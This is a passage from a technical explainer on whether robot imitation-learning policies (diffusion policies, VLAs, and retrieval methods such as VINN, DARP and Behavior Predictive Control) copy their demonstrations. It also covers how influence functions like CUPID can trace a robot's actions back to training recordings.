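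Whether ALT raises a warning depends heavily on the threshold, γ. With γ at 0.9, the version without the gripper's position raised a warning in all seven altered scenes. With γ at 0.75, it raised a warning in two and found the right recording in the other five. Most of the warnings at 0.9 were therefore for scenes that ALT could have handled. He and colleagues say that the threshold and other settings needed careful tuning.

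### Why sparse data favour copying

The training objective favours copying when data are sparse. As in the post example, a network trained by flow matching learns an average of recorded actions. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so each recorded observation usually comes with only one recorded action chunk, and the average is then that chunk. A network that fitted its training data perfectly would therefore reproduce the recorded chunk at every recorded observation, whatever noise it started from.

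A policy's behaviour between recorded observations depends on the network, because the objective doesn't determine it. He and colleagues illustrate this with a diffusion model trained to learn the outline of a star. With about 9.5 million parameters and 20 training points, the model only reproduced those points, but with 100,000 points it filled in the outline. In experiments with other shapes, models trained on few points could still fill short gaps, but not long ones.

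Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, using an artificial task with observations and actions of 16 numbers each. Only one number in the observation mattered, and the first number in the action had to fall in one of four ranges that depended on it. The other 15 numbers in the action were random, so a policy could match all 16 closely only by copying a recorded action.

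When trained on 1,000 observation–action pairs, the diffusion policy mostly reproduced recorded actions for recorded observations, and it used only one of the four ranges for each observation. For new observations, it still gave practically the same action on every draw, but that action was less often a copy. A policy can therefore consistently choose one action without copying it from one recording. When trained on 100,000 pairs, the policy almost never reproduced a recorded action and used the four ranges much as the demonstrator did.

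Chew Chia and colleagues think typical robot datasets are in or near the sparse range, but they rely partly on He and colleagues, so this isn't independent confirmation. Their numbers are also hard to translate into robot data, because 50,000 robot pairs may come from only fifty runs.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, found a similar pattern in standard simulated tasks. In one, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target and can sometimes go around either side. Even when both routes were possible, actions sampled repeatedly from a flow-matching policy formed a single cluster. Using the average of 64 samples instead of one random sample lowered success only from 97% to 95% on this task, and from 80% to 76% on a precise insertion task called Tool-Hang.

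In the corridor example, averaging caused a crash because the observations before the swerve were identical. Real cameras don't produce identical observations. Pan and colleagues think data are usually too sparse to contain conflicting actions for very similar observations, so policies learn to switch quickly between actions as the observation changes. Which way a real robot goes may then depend on a small difference in the image, such as the position of the post or an irrelevant shadow, rather than on random noise.

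### Tasks on which simple copying fails

Pan and colleagues also tested whether policies could be working as lookup tables. For Tool-Hang, they used a program that finds the five most similar recorded situations and blends their actions, giving closer matches more weight. It succeeded in at most 12% of runs, while flow-matching policies averaged 78%. They conclude that a lookup table can't explain success on such tasks, although it might on easier ones, such as picking up a can.

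This result rules out only one kind of lookup table. The program blended five recordings instead of replaying one, and blending good actions can produce a bad one. Its success also depended on how it measured similarity. A trained network that copied one recording at a time could still do much better if it chose the recordings well.

Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, take the network away altogether. Their policy keeps the demonstrations and calculates each noise-removal step from them directly. The weight of recorded chunk aᵢ is proportional to

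exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖² / 2σ² − ‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2h²),

where x is the present noisy action, σ the amount of noise left, z the present observation and zᵢ the recorded one. (The full formula also rescales aᵢ as the noise changes.) The designer chooses the width h, which sets how similar an observation must be to count.

In the example of the cup that stands 4 cm from one recorded place and 6 cm from another, z is the cup's position. At the start x is pure noise, so only the observations affect the weights. If h is 1 cm, the nearer recording has over 99.99% of the weight, and the policy copies it. If h is 5 cm, the nearer recording has about 60% of the weight.

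Even then, the action settles on one of the recorded chunks instead of blending the two, because the first term in the formula dominates as the noise shrinks. It settles on the nearer chunk in about 60% of draws. A policy can therefore use many recordings to compute an action and still copy just one. To get real blends, Mishra and Manchester also make many small random changes to x and average the results. A second setting controls the size of these changes.

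They compared their policy with one that copies the nearest recorded action and with published results for a trained diffusion policy. The figures are success rates in percent, except on the block-pushing task Push-T, where they are the percentage of the target covered.

| Simulated task | Copying the nearest action | Closed-form policy | Trained diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 63 | 80 | 79 |
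| Can | 2 | 29 | 100 |
| Square | 14 | 80 | 89 |
| Transport | 1 | 59 | 84 |
| Tool-Hang | 7 | 20 | 87 |

Copying the nearest action almost never worked on the can task, which Pan and colleagues thought a lookup table might handle. But ALT, which also copies, succeeded every time with the cup. The tasks differ, but the way a program compares observations probably matters too. Mishra and Manchester say their own policy is limited mainly by how well it judges an observation's closeness to the demonstrations. Some of the trained network's advantage may therefore come from choosing better recordings rather than inventing new actions.

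He et al. also claim that a diffusion policy has to overfit its demonstrations to work well. When they stopped training at the lowest validation loss, after about 650 steps, the policy couldn't yet reproduce even the training actions accurately. By contrast, Yeganegi, Yu et al. (2026), in *PAC-DP*, found that an ordinary diffusion policy's success on Push-T gradually fell to 86.1% as it overfitted. A version with a penalty that discourages overfitting ended at 93.7%.

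The same penalty raised success on Tool-Hang from 40.1% to 73.8%, but lowered it from 92.0% to 90.0% on Square and from 76.1% to 70.1% on Transport. Policies therefore don't always need to overfit to perform well, but reducing overfitting doesn't always help. Yeganegi and colleagues did not measure how closely their policies' actions matched individual demonstrations, so a policy that overfits less might still copy them.

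### Evidence from large models

VLAs learn from many more recordings, which should make copying less likely. But developers often fine-tune them on a much smaller set for a particular robot or task. The evidence about what VLAs copy is also indirect.

Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that the standard test reuses the training tasks with barely noticeable changes, and attributes scores above 90% largely to rote memorisation. It may overstate the role of memorisation, since a model that generalised well would also score highly on nearly unchanged tasks. As with the cup at its trained places, a high score does not show whether a model memorised or generalised.

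Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, changed something that should affect the movement. Xu made containers in LIBERO heavier and signalled the change in the instruction or the image. In one task, "the milk" became "the full carton of milk" and its mass rose from 31.7 to 308.9 grams. Xu then compared the first ten commands after the grasp:

R = average difference between the two conditions / average difference between runs within a condition.

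An R of 1 means that the extra weight changed the commands no more than repeating the task did. Most results for the six VLAs were close to 1. SmolVLA lifted differently when the instruction included the word "full" (R = 1.38), but its lifting changed almost as much with the word "empty" (R = 1.35). Two other models lifted containers with visible contents faster, whereas people lift heavier objects more slowly.

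These VLAs seem to reuse a learned lifting movement without adapting it to the weight. They could equally have learned the movement from one recording or from thousands. Xu suggests that demonstrations may mostly show a single way of lifting many different objects, in which case a model could generalise from all of them and still learn nothing about weight.

Other researchers look for traces of individual recordings inside the models. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes a method that sorts a model's internal features into general ones and "memorized" ones, which respond to particular episodes, objects or short pieces of a movement. Xu cites work by Swann and colleagues that found episode-specific features in VLAs. Such a feature could help an engineer find a relevant recording. But Gerigk and colleagues' task-scrubbing experiments showed that a model can contain information that doesn't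 control its actions.

New combinations of familiar steps are a harder test. Suppose some demonstrations show a robot putting a cup in a drawer and then a plate on a shelf, and others show it putting a bowl in the drawer and then a cup on the shelf. The robot is then told to put the cup in the drawer and the bowl on the shelf. No single recording shows the whole task, but the robot might join pieces of two. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) points out that the same skill can require different actions when the observation differs, so the old recordings don't directly specify what to do. For example, the bowl may now be where the plate used to be. Success would show that the model can recombine what it learned, though it might still be copying short pieces of movement and adjusting them.

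### Choosing which recording to copy

If the robot's path matches demonstration 12 almost perfectly, that recording accounts for the path, the speed and when the gripper closes, but not for why the policy followed demonstration 12 instead of demonstration 13.

In the two scenes where He and colleagues' policy followed the wrong recording, a person had made a good grasp in that recording, but with the cup somewhere else. The recording explains how the robot moved, but the mistake was in choosing that recording, and the altered image had affected the choice. The VLAs that picked up a Coke can when told to move a spoon may have made a similar mistake on a larger scale, selecting the wrong task based on how the scene looked.

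To find out what determined the choice, an engineer can change one thing at a time and see when the robot switches to another recording. This is easier with a policy that copies, because its path jumps from one recording to another, whereas the path of a policy that blends several may shift only slightly. If the path jumps when the cup moves, the policy is probably responding to the cup. A jump when only a shadow moves reveals a fault that the engineer would not have found by studying demonstration 12. Several features may act together, so a change that has no effect alone could still matter when combined with another.

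## Explaining an action by similar demonstrations

An engineer can explain a robot's action by showing a training demonstration in which a person did much the same thing in much the same situation. This is called a supporting demonstration. For example, if the robot reaches to the left of the kettle, the engineer might show demonstration 12, in which the demonstrator also reached to the left. Even people who know little about machine learning tend to understand such explanations.

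However, demonstration 12 may have had nothing to do with the robot's action. With an ordinary cloned policy, a separate program looks for a similar demonstration after the robot has acted. A retrieval policy instead finds similar demonstrations first and computes the action from them, but the person at the screen may see the same recording in both cases.

### Demonstrations looked up afterwards

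A lookup program needs a measure of distance between the current observation and the recorded ones. The simplest measure compares the camera images pixel by pixel. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that this measure fails. The engineer runs the same lookup for a trained network and for one whose parameters are still random. Comparing raw inputs returns the same examples for both networks, even though they work differently, so it can't explain either of them.

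Comparing features from a network's last hidden layer passed the test, but Hanawa and colleagues call the test a minimal requirement, and they ran it on image classifiers, not robots. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes a refinement that gives more weight to the features that contributed most to the output. When a network mistook a handwritten 6 for a 1, this method explained the mistake by returning a training image of a 1. A similar method might show which scene from the demonstrations a robot had confused with the current one.

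*How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) tested how closely VLAs agree with such a lookup, using 1,693 demonstrations on LIBERO, the collection of simulated household tasks. One of the paper's programs finds the 13 most similar recorded moments, at most one per demonstration, and blends the action chunks that followed. It succeeded in 91.7% of runs without policy training, while π0.5, the best of nine VLAs, reached 97.7%. Replaying only the nearest recording lowered the program's success to 78.6%.

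The researchers then compared the VLAs' action chunks with the predictions of a simpler lookup. Their measure, R², is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than the average action. R² ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 for eight VLAs and was 0.78 for chunks from human demonstrations that the lookup had not seen, so several VLAs matched the lookup more closely than people did.

Any two programs that can grasp a cup will send similar commands, so this agreement doesn't show that the VLAs work like a lookup. Another result suggests that a VLA and a lookup can act differently. Grachev and colleagues ran a lookup on features taken from inside π0-FAST, a variant of π0, in scenes with altered cameras, objects or instructions. The lookup succeeded in 74.0% of runs, while π0-FAST itself succeeded in 25.7%. In many runs, therefore, the recorded actions would have worked, but the VLA did something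 else. An engineer who used this lookup to explain those failures would have cited demonstrations that the robot did not follow.

An engineer can catch some of these cases by comparing the robot's action with the recorded one. If the two differ, the demonstration doesn't explain the action, but a match doesn't show that the demonstration influenced it. The person who sees the explanation can check even less. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that it is hard to verify that a cited example is the nearest one without access to the whole set.

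### Policies that compute actions from demonstrations

A retrieval policy avoids part of this problem because the cited demonstrations are inputs to the calculation. The Action Lookup Table, which replays a single recording, is a simple example. An earlier policy called VINN blends several. Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, first trained a network to turn camera images into features, without using the recorded actions. During a run, VINN finds the k recorded images whose features are closest to those of the present image and averages their actions:

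action = Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ) aᵢ / Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ),

where dᵢ is the distance to the i-th recorded image and aᵢ is the action recorded there. A value of k around 10 worked well.

With 71 demonstrations of opening cabinet doors, VINN opened the door in 80% of 30 runs on a real robot. A network trained to predict actions from the same features did so in 53.3%, and one trained directly on the images never opened the door. But VINN depends heavily on its features. When they came from a network trained only on general photographs, it grasped the handle in 20% of runs and never opened the door.

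VINN assumes that similar observations call for similar actions and that the average of several good actions is also good. Both assumptions fail in the corridor example, where VINN would average left and right and steer the robot into the post.

Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, put a neural network between the demonstrations and the action. Their method, DARP, finds the k nearest recorded states. For each one, the network receives the recorded state sᵢ, the recorded action aᵢ and the difference between sᵢ and the present state s. It proposes an action, and DARP averages the k proposals:

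action = (1/k) Σᵢ f(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ − s).

The network can thus learn how to adjust a recorded action when the cup is a little further to the left. On a real robot that had to screw a leg into a small table, DARP succeeded in 92% of runs, compared with 44% for an ordinary clone. DARP also did much better than plain averaging of neighbours on four simulated walking and running robots.

But DARP's citations are weaker explanations than VINN's. The network receives both sᵢ and sᵢ − s, which together determine the present state s, so it could compute the action from s alone and ignore what the demonstrator did. When Pfeifer and colleagues removed the recorded actions from the input in a block-stacking task, performance changed only modestly, whereas the differences sᵢ − s were crucial. Choosing neighbours at random worked poorly, so it does matter which demonstrations DARP retrieves. Still, it is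 doubtful that the robot acts as it does because the demonstrator did, since the policy works almost as well without the demonstrator's actions as input.

### Behavior Predictive Control

Adang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also blend recorded actions in *Training-free Behavior Cloning*, but they choose the weights differently. Their method, Behavior Predictive Control (BPC), compares short histories of observations and actions instead of single images. In most of their simulated tasks, a history covers the last ten steps. BPC repeats the following calculation for every action.

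1. **Search.** BPC finds the recorded histories closest to the present one, using a distance fitted to the demonstrations beforehand. In one version, a linear formula predicts the coming actions from a history, and two histories count as close if their predictions are similar.
2. **Reconstruction.** It looks for weights that combine the retrieved histories into a close match for the present one. The weights must sum to 1, but some may be negative.
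3. **Continuation.** It applies the same weights to the actions that came next in the recordings.
4. **Correction.** It adds a correction, which a fitted formula computes from the same retrieved moments.

Write z for the present history, hᵢ for the retrieved ones and gᵢ for their weights. The second step minimises

½ ‖Σᵢ gᵢhᵢ − z‖² + λ‖g‖,

where λ sets a penalty on large weights. The third step then gives the action Σᵢ gᵢaᵢ.

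Suppose there are two demonstrations of reaching for a cup, one with the cup 10 cm from the robot and one with it 20 cm away. The history consists only of the cup's position, and there is no penalty and no correction. If the cup now stands at 16 cm, the weights have to satisfy

g₁ + g₂ = 1 and 10g₁ + 20g₂ = 16,

which gives 0.4 and 0.6. If the demonstrators' next commands moved the gripper 1 cm and 2 cm, BPC moves it 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6 cm, a tenth of the way to the cup, as the demonstrators did.

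With the cup at 24 cm, the weights are −0.4 and 1.4, and the command is −0.4 × 1 + 1.4 × 2 = 2.4 cm. The table compares BPC with VINN's formula, with distances in centimetres. The last column gives the position the blended movement is heading for.

| Cup | Method | Weight of the 10 cm demonstration | Weight of the 20 cm demonstration | Heading for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 cm | VINN's formula | 0.12 | 0.88 | 18.8 cm |
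| 16 cm | BPC | 0.4 | 0.6 | 16 cm |
| 24 cm | VINN's formula | 0.00 | 1.00 | 20 cm |
| 24 cm | BPC | −0.4 | 1.4 | 24 cm |

VINN weights each demonstration by how close it is to the present situation, but the weighted average of the demonstrated situations need not match the present one. The weights are also never negative, so VINN can't extrapolate beyond the demonstrations.

Extrapolating beyond the demonstrations assumes that the demonstrators' behaviour continues in a straight line, but people might lean forward for a distant cup and move quite differently. Adang and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error, which is proportional to Σ |gᵢ|dᵢ² when the reconstruction is exact. The sum is 24 for the cup at 16 cm and about 101 for the cup at 24 cm, so the bound is about four times as large for the farther cup.

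The weights 0.4 and 0.6 are easy to put into words: the robot did something between the two demonstrations, a little closer to the second. A weight of −0.4 is hard to read as "I followed this example", since the robot moved away from what that demonstrator did. With only two demonstrations, an engineer can rewrite the sum:

−0.4a₁ + 1.4a₂ = a₂ + 0.4(a₂ − a₁).

The robot did what the second demonstrator did, plus 0.4 times the difference between the two demonstrators' actions. This is a reasonable explanation, but it would be hard to find a similar one for dozens of retrieved histories with both positive and negative weights.

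Ignoring the signs of the weights makes the display simpler but misleading. Adang and colleagues do this in their pictures of drone flights, where they colour each demonstration by its share of the total absolute weight. For the cup at 24 cm, this would give shares of 22% and 78%, which wrongly implies that the robot took about a fifth of its movement from the nearer cup.

The weights also depend on which other demonstrations are available. If a third demonstration has the cup at 15 cm, many combinations reconstruct 16 cm exactly. A very small penalty selects the combination with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives the first demonstration about 0.23, the second 0.43 and the third 0.33. If the third demonstrator also moved a tenth of the way, the command is still 1.6 cm, even though the first demonstration's weight has fallen from 0.4 to 0.23. A weight is therefore a poor measure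 of how much a demonstration mattered. A demonstration's influence depends on whether the action would change without it.

### Results and situations that look the same

Adang and colleagues compared BPC with a fine-tuned π0.5 on a real robot arm, with 40 runs per task. In Coffee, the robot puts a bag of coffee beans on a drawer unit. In Drawer, it opens a drawer, puts a sponge inside and closes it. In Switch, the bag starts on either of two plates and the robot moves it to the other.

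| Task | BPC | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 36 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Drawer | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Switch | 34 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Fitting BPC took between 30 seconds and two minutes, while fine-tuning π0.5 took 20 hours. BPC used images of only 16 by 16 pixels and no network to extract features. In Grachev and colleagues' lookup, images of that size lowered success on LIBERO from 91.7% to 57.2%, and to zero on a group of ten tasks that share a scene with several small objects. BPC's real tasks were easier in this respect because each had its own set of demonstrations, so the program did not have to identify the task.

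The large gap on Switch comes from perceptual aliasing, which means that different situations look the same. When the bag is halfway between the plates, the camera image is nearly identical whichever way the bag is moving, but the correct actions are opposite. BPC's history shows which way the bag has been moving, while π0.5 receives only the current image and has no information about where the bag came from. π0.5's eight successes are fewer than a random choice of plate would probably have given. Perhaps it chose again with every new observation, like the robot moving back and forth in front of the post.

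The result is therefore mainly evidence that using a history helps, and a neural policy can use one too. *UniMem* (Osterberg, Wang and Schwager, 2026) added a memory of past events and images to π0.5. In a simulated task of picking up a box and putting it down once, π0.5 succeeded in 52% of runs without the memory and 100% with it. Across five such tasks, the average success rate rose from 29.6% to 93.4%. Adang and colleagues did not test π0.5 with a memory on Switch.

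A history also changes the content of the explanation. A person asked halfway through Switch why they are moving the bag to the right would say that it came from the left plate. BPC's short history may no longer include the left plate, in which case BPC cites demonstrations in which the bag was also moving right. The explanation then amounts to "the bag is moving right because it was already moving right". This is accurate, and continuing to move right leads to the correct plate in this task. But the copycat policies failed because they continued the previous action when they should have changed it.

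A short history doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. BPC also controlled a small drone flying through two gates, using three demonstrations of a loop and four of a figure of eight. The drone completed all ten loops and eight of ten figures of eight. Perceptual aliasing caused both failures. In one, the drone repeated part of the route, and in the other it ended by flying through the lower gate opening instead of the upper one. A list of the cited demonstrations could show an engineer that the drone had matched its situation to the wrong part of the route.

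On eight simulated tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each, BPC performed nearly as well as the trained policies on average but did badly on some tasks. The figures are success rates in percent. Sparse Diffusion Policy is a trained diffusion policy.

| Task | BPC | π0.5 | Sparse Diffusion Policy | DARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee (simulated) | 97 | 74 | 83 | 48 |
| Stacking three blocks | 62 | 85 | 76 | 4 |
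| Nut | 12 | 31 | 42 | 2 |
| Mean of all eight tasks | 73 | 77 | 76 | 52 |

BPC also succeeded in only 24% of runs on Pen, a task for a simulated hand, while a diffusion policy succeeded in 58%. The researchers don't know why these tasks are hard for BPC. Like VINN, BPC assumes that the situation determines what the expert would do next.

### How much the cited demonstrations explain

According to Adang and colleagues, BPC makes it possible to "causally trace policy outputs back to the source training data". This is true of the blended action Σᵢ gᵢaᵢ, because anyone with the recordings and the weights can recompute the sum, and changing a recorded action changes the result by the size of that change times that action's weight.

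The correction is harder to trace. To fit it, the researchers predicted the action at every recorded moment from other recordings, leaving out any that overlapped in time. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the remaining errors from the retrieved observations, the retrieved actions and the differences from the present observation. Every demonstration influenced the formula's coefficients, including those that BPC doesn't cite. The cited moments are inputs to the correction, but they all count equally there, so the displayed weights don't describe their role in it.

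Adang and colleagues measured the importance of the correction by removing it. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Simulated task | BPC | BPC without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 97 | 90 |
| Hammer | 99 | 94 |
| Mug | 78 | 24 |
| Stacking two blocks | 95 | 6 |
| Stacking three blocks | 62 | 1 |
| Mean of all eight tasks | 73 | 42 |

The blend of recorded actions is nearly enough by itself in Coffee and Hammer, but it almost always fails in the stacking tasks. An explanation of a stacking action that lists only demonstrations and weights therefore leaves out the correction, which the robot needed to succeed. The success rates don't show how large the correction was at a given moment, and a few millimetres may decide whether a block stays on the stack. But BPC computes the correction separately, so a log could record its size next to the blended action. The cited demonstrations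 account for most of the movement if the blend moves the gripper 16 mm and the correction adds 1 mm, but not if the correction is 20 mm in the opposite direction.

The choice of demonstrations also depends on recordings that BPC doesn't cite, because the researchers fitted the distance to all the recordings. Using an unfitted distance lowered mean success from 73% to 65%. If most of the demonstrators moved faster when the lamp was on, the fitted distance would treat the lamp as important, which could change the demonstrations that BPC cites. An engineer could check this by switching the lamp off, as with a policy that copies.

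BPC's citations are still much better evidence of why a robot acted than a lookup made afterwards. Suppose a BPC robot is carrying a cup to the shelf, and somebody briefly holds its arm halfway. Because its recent history now shows a still arm, the closest matches would probably all come from the demonstration in which the phone rang and the arm stayed still for thirty seconds. The robot might then stay where it is. The log would show that demonstration cited repeatedly, and an engineer who watched it would see the stillness. The citation wouldn't justify the pause, but the engineer would know which recording to remove. With a neural policy, an engineer who found the same recording by searching could only suspect that it had caused the pause.

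### Which demonstrations count as similar

The explanation "It did this because the situation was similar" is informative only if people know what "similar" means. BPC's distance treats two histories as close when they lead to similar actions. Carrying a full glass and carrying an empty one could count as nearly the same situation if the demonstrators moved the same way with both, though a person worried about spills would disagree. It is also somewhat circular to defend an action by citing situations that count as similar because people acted that way in them.

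Comparing the images instead brings in irrelevant details and can miss the purpose of the task. In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a VLA that receives recorded moments as extra input. They gave it five of the 20 demonstrations for each task, chosen in different ways. To find the most useful ones, they ran the robot with 60 random sets of five and estimated from the results how much each demonstration helped. They then tested the choices from new starting positions, in 760 runs across 19 tasks.

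| How the five demonstrations were chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest measured usefulness | 66.4% |
| Most similar images | 55.7% |
| At random | 55.5% |
| Lowest measured usefulness | 43.8% |

Choosing demonstrations by similarity was no better than choosing them at random. In a separate test, Li and colleagues mixed the demonstrations of two tasks. Comparing images always selected demonstrations of the right task when the scenes looked different, but did no better than chance when the two tasks shared a scene. When the robot's task was to put a wine bottle on a rack, the most similar demonstration came from the other task in 57.5% of scenes. A person would reject a demonstration of the wrong task as an explanation, however similar the images were.

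Measured usefulness would be hard to use instead, because it required 600 runs per task and the scores of individual demonstrations were unreliable. When the researchers scored the demonstrations separately on two halves of the starting positions, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.14. The scores were good enough to select a helpful group of five demonstrations, but not to identify which individual demonstrations had helped.

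People can also say directly what they find similar. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three robot movements at a time and asked which two were most alike. A network then learned a distance that agreed with the answers. This approach relies on people judging similarity by what matters to them. For example, two movements that keep a coffee mug close to the table and away from a laptop may count as similar even if the arm takes different paths. In simulation, the method helped a program learn what people wanted from a robot. The benefit with real participants was much smaller, partly because they found the movements hard to compare on a screen, and some struggled to weigh one feature against another.

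In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) warn against using such a distance to choose the demonstrations people see while the policy keeps using its own. An example chosen with a different measure of similarity from the model's may convince people without reflecting how the model reached its answer, which the paper calls "persuasion rather than justification".

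To address this, Liu and colleagues train one network both to classify images and to agree with people's judgments of similarity. Participants without medical training used examples chosen by this network to decide whether chest X-rays showed pneumonia, and 79.1% of their answers were correct. They did worse with examples chosen by a network trained only to classify. Liu and colleagues expect some trade-off between accuracy and agreement with people, but in a test with artificial images, their network classified perfectly and matched a simulated person's judgments well.

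A retrieval policy could use a distance trained in the same way, with demonstrators judging which recorded situations are alike. The demonstrations shown as the explanation would then be the ones the policy used to choose the action, and people would be more likely to see why they were relevant. The robot might complete fewer tasks, since a distance that people find sensible isn't necessarily the best one for predicting actions. People may also judge similarity by things that no sensor recorded, such as whether a phone was ringing.

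## Explaining an action by the demonstrations that influenced it

A demonstration can affect a robot's action even if it looks nothing like the current scene. All the demonstrations shape the same parameters in a neural policy, so a recording of a drawer being closed may change how the robot lifts a cup. A search for similar scenes would miss that recording. To find it, an engineer has to work out what the policy would do if it had been trained without that recording.

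The direct way to find out how a demonstration affected an action is to delete the demonstration, retrain the policy and compare the actions. Adang and colleagues took 20 hours to fine-tune π0.5, so testing fifty demonstrations one at a time would take about six weeks at that rate. Most methods therefore estimate how the action would change if the demonstration had more or less weight in training. This predicted change is the demonstration's influence.

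### A policy with three training examples

For a policy with a single parameter, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. In state s, the policy outputs the action θs. Its training data are the pairs (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 5), with the state first and the action second. Least squares gives

θ = Σ sᵢaᵢ / Σ sᵢ² = 12 / 6 = 2,

so the action at s = 3 is 6.

Without the pair (2, 5), θ would be 1 and the action would be 3. Without one of the pairs (1, 1), θ would be 2.2 and the action would be 6.6. The pair (2, 5) therefore raised the action, while the other two lowered it. A list of similar examples wouldn't show that some of them lowered the action.

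An influence function predicts such changes without retraining. Its formula is

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

- z is one training example and ℓ(z) is the policy's loss on it.
- ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of that loss, the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest. It is zero for an example that the policy already fits perfectly.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives small movements where the training data hold the parameters firmly and large ones where they barely constrain them.
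- f is the quantity to explain, here the action at s = 3, and ∇f describes how it changes with the parameters.

The formula comes from giving z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + εℓ(z). The gradient is zero at the new minimum, so HΔθ + ε∇ℓ(z) = 0 for a small shift Δθ. Solving for Δθ and multiplying by ∇f gives a change in f of εI(z). Because L averages over n examples, leaving z out corresponds to ε = −1/n, and the predicted change in f is −I(z)/n.

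With the squared error, the pair (2, 5) has a gradient of −4, H is 4 and ∇f is 3. Its influence is −3 × ¼ × (−4) = 3, so the predicted change is −3/3 = −1.

| Left out | Actual change in the action | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | −3 | −1 |
| One pair (1, 1) | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Both pairs (1, 1) | +1.5 | +1.0 |

The estimate for (2, 5) is too small because the formula uses the curvature of the loss with that pair still included. The pair contributes 4 of the 6 units in Σs², and without it the remaining data hold θ much less firmly. In least squares the error has an exact size:

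actual change = estimate / (1 − h),

where h is the example's share of Σs². For (2, 5), h is ⅔ and the actual change is three times the estimate. For one of the others, h is ⅙ and the factor is only 1.2. An ordinary example among 50,000 has a tiny h, so its estimate is nearly exact. Influence functions thus underestimate unusual examples, which are often the ones an engineer is looking for.

The demonstration with the phone call is such an example. Suppose the robot's speed halfway to the shelf depends only on the 1,750 readings recorded there. A policy trained on the squared error moves at a seventh of the normal speed. Deleting the phone-call demonstration would restore the full speed, an increase of 0.86 of the normal speed, but the first-order estimate of the increase is only 0.12. This estimate is still 49 times the estimate for any other demonstration, so a ranking would put the phone-call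 demonstration first.

The estimate fails completely under the absolute error. The robot stands still because most of the readings are "stay still", and slightly changing one demonstration's weight doesn't alter that majority. The estimated influence is therefore zero, although deleting that demonstration would make the robot move.

### From least squares to neural networks

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions, an old statistical tool, into deep learning. The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with one lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition.

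Koh and Liang tested the influence estimates on a model that classifies handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit, the predicted changes matched the actual changes after retraining. The predictions also matched for 100 images on a small convolutional network. But they retrained that network from its existing parameters rather than from scratch, which keeps the new network close to the old one and so favours a method that predicts small shifts.

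The estimates can be very accurate where the assumptions hold. *Stochastic Trajectory Influence Functions for LQR* (2026) compares them with exact retraining on simple linear control problems, such as a motor and a hovering drone, leaving out one recorded trajectory at a time. The better of two versions ranked the trajectories almost exactly as retraining did, with rank correlations between 0.97 and 0.998. The other version ignored how leaving out a trajectory changes the estimated noise, and its correlation fell as low as 0.68, so an incomplete formula can rank trajectories poorly even in simple problems.

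### CUPID

A robot's success depends on hundreds of actions in a row, and nobody records the correct action for each step of a rollout. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the problem into two parts.

They first define the action influence, for which f is ln π(a′ | s′), the log-probability of the action a′ that the robot took in situation s′. If a training pair has a positive action influence, giving it more weight would have made the robot's action more likely. A demonstration's influence on the action is the sum of the action influences of its pairs.

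Action influence addresses what produced an action, without regard to whether the action was good. To assess demonstrations, Agia and colleagues combine it with the result of each rollout:

score of a demonstration = average over rollouts of R × (its total influence on the actions in the rollout).

R is +1 if the robot completed the task and −1 if it failed, and the full formula also divides by the length of the run. Suppose the influences of demonstration 12 add up to 0.3 in a successful run and to 0.5 and 0.1 in two failed runs. Its score is (0.3 − 0.5 − 0.1)/3 = −0.1, so deleting it should help slightly, even though it supported the robot's actions in the successful run.

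This score estimates how the policy's expected result would change if the demonstration had more weight. The method doesn't need a model of the robot's surroundings, because the policy's parameters affect only the probabilities of the commands, not what each command does. For example, a given command moves a cup in the same way whichever policy sent it.

A policy with 24 million parameters has a Hessian with 576 trillion entries, which is too many to calculate with in practice. CUPID therefore approximates the calculation with an existing technique called TRAK, which compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers by random projection and builds a substitute for the Hessian from the compressed gradients. For the fifty cup demonstrations, the compressed gradients would take up about 0.8 gigabytes. Once an engineer has stored them, they can explain another action by computing only that action's gradient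 and doing some multiplication.

The other approximation concerns diffusion policies, for which the probability of an action is hard to calculate. Agia and colleagues replaced both the log-probability and the training loss with the average squared size of the predicted noise. They found that using the training loss, which is the error in predicting the added noise, worked poorly because the training examples with the highest scores rarely resembled the robot's actions. Earlier research on diffusion models had found that scores calculated from the size of the predicted noise agree better with the actual effects of removing data.

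An explanation based on these scores is slightly circular. The researchers rejected one formula partly because its top examples did not look relevant, so if the replacement formula's top examples do look relevant, that is weak evidence that they influenced the action.

### Three tests of CUPID

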